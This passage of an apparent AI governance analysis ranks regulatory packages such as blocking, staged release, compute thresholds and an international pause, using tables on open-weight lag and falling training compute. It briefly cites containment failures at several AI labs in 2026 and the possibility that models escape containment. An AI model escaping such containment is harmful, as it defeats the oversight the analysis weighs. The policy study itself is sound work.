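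| Threshold, isolated test computers and incident reports | Partly meets the target for harm before release |
| Reporting, whistleblower protection and government testing | Meets none of the targets alone, but supplies evidence for all of them |

Winter and Bullock propose the last package in *Radical Optionality*. They complain that the precautionary principle gives "little guidance about what, specifically, to regulate", and want governments to build the capacity to regulate while imposing only negligible burdens on companies. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also recommends the capacity for early action that governments can scale up, and rules that respond quickly to changing conditions.

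Such a package is cheap for companies, but it restricts nothing when it takes effect, so ranking it first would repeat the mistake of choosing the warning label. It could become a qualifying adaptive plan if the law specified in advance which test result would trigger a restriction and what that restriction would be. It is worth adding to the other packages either way, because government testing would help show whether blocking and filtering meet their targets.

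The packages leave out the *resilience* measures that Kapoor and Narayanan prefer, such as screening DNA orders and paying experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals and schools. These measures don't restrict models, which the version used here requires. A version aimed at preventing the attack would include them, and screening might then be less costly than any restriction on AI. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is a serious objection to using this version, but they concede that resilience needs many institutions to act together and that the US government's record on it has been underwhelming.

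### If open-weight models catch up sooner or later

The ranking for hacking depends on how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Suppose the regulator no longer aims to keep the ability from the public indefinitely, only to give defenders a six-month head start. Any measure that applies only to a closed model then fails if an open-weight model catches up in less than six months.

| Estimated lag | What it measures | Is a six-month head start possible? |
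|---|---|---|
| About 3 months | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026, from Raschka | No |
| 4 months | Average general ability in 2026, from Epoch AI | No |
| 6 to 7 months | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3, from Barry | Barely |
| 8 to 10 months | Tests with private questions, from *How far behind are open models?* | Yes |
| 7 to 20 months | Exploit writing at the level of Mythos Preview, if past trends continue | Yes |

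*How far behind are open models?* found a gap of only 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions. Private questions are harder to train for, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

If the lag is six months or more, blocking with access for defenders ranks first, because the public can use the rest of the model in the meantime. A restricted stage is the alternative if the safeguards are not ready. If the lag is four months, neither measure meets the target. Only an agreement that also stopped other developers from publishing comparable weights could meet it, at a much higher cost. The regulator could instead lower the target to three months, and blocking would then rank first again.

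A short lag also makes a restriction on defenders more likely to fail the consistency test, because attackers can soon download an equally good model. A regulator should therefore review any restriction on hacking when the first comparable open-weight model appears, or exempt defenders from the start.

### If the same ability needs less computation

The cost of training affects every package that relies on a threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how long each threshold would keep covering new models with that ability, under the three rates of progress discussed earlier.

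| Computation needed | Months until a model below 10²⁶ can have the ability | Months until a model below 10²⁵ can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 8 months | 13 | 39 |
| Halves every 6 months | 10 | 29 |
| Falls 60-fold a year | 3 | 10 |

At first, both thresholds cover the ability, and 10²⁶ is the less costly one. On the slower estimates, only 10²⁵ still covers it after 10 to 13 months, and neither does after 29 to 39 months. The least costly package that still meets the target is then one that bases its duties on tests of each model's abilities. On the fastest estimate, both thresholds stop covering the ability within a year, probably before a legislature could amend the law.

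Data from Epoch AI suggest that the slower estimates may be too reassuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 142.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 with 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth as many. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 with 5.8 × 10²⁴. GPT-5, released the previous August, scored only slightly higher, at 150.0, and probably needed over ten times as many operations as Kimi K2.5.

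In each pair, the model trained with less compute falls below the EU's threshold. These pairs do not establish a rate of progress, because the companies may have differed in efficiency all along, and general scores do not measure weapons knowledge. But they add two cases, besides R1 and GPT-4.5, in which a fixed threshold could miss a model about as capable as one it covers.

### A full pause

A full pause, in which nobody trains a more capable model, is a useful test of the method because it is the most burdensome precaution under discussion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for stopping before developers train dangerous systems, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

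A pause would prevent the public from misusing new hosted models, but so does blocking where the safeguards qualify. Blocking sacrifices fewer benefits than a pause because people can still use the new model for nearly everything, which is also why it sacrifices fewer than withholding one model. Someone who thinks new models do more harm than good even in ordinary use would reject this ranking, since they would count the lost use as a benefit. A pause would also do nothing about weights that people have already downloaded.

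Blocking and staging begin too late to prevent harm before release, and a threshold mainly produces information. Isolating the computers used for training and testing would be a much cheaper precaution if it worked. But LawAI lists containment failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute announced within a few weeks in 2026. If no containment method can reliably hold the next generation of models, a pause might be the only measure that meets the target.

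The cost of a pause would then not rule it out, because no cheaper measure would qualify. Jones's calculation could help a government decide whether the protection was worth the cost, but that is a cost-benefit question. A pause could still fail Steel's consistency test. Slower economic growth would not normally count as a catastrophe, but a pause by one country could fail if it plausibly let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead and cause the same disaster.

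An international pause would avoid that problem if governments kept to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium serves a state's own interest when the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with what the state could gain by racing. Cooperation is therefore possible, but governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether a moratorium is in their interest. Druzin and colleagues note that industry leaders called for a six-month pause in 2023 and no pause followed.

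A pause also has to limit more than computation, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If governments capped training at 10²⁵ operations for five years while the computation needed kept halving every eight months, developers could end the pause with models that would have needed about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations at its start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore includes limits on research into better methods. These limits add to the cost of a pause and make violations harder to detect.

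According to the proposal, five years might also not be enough. Under the efficiency requirement, a shorter pause is better than a longer one if both meet the target, but nobody knows how long developers would need to make containment reliable. Governments could tie the end of the pause to a containment test instead of a date. Once a method passed, a pause would no longer be the only qualifying measure, and containment, the less costly one, would replace it.
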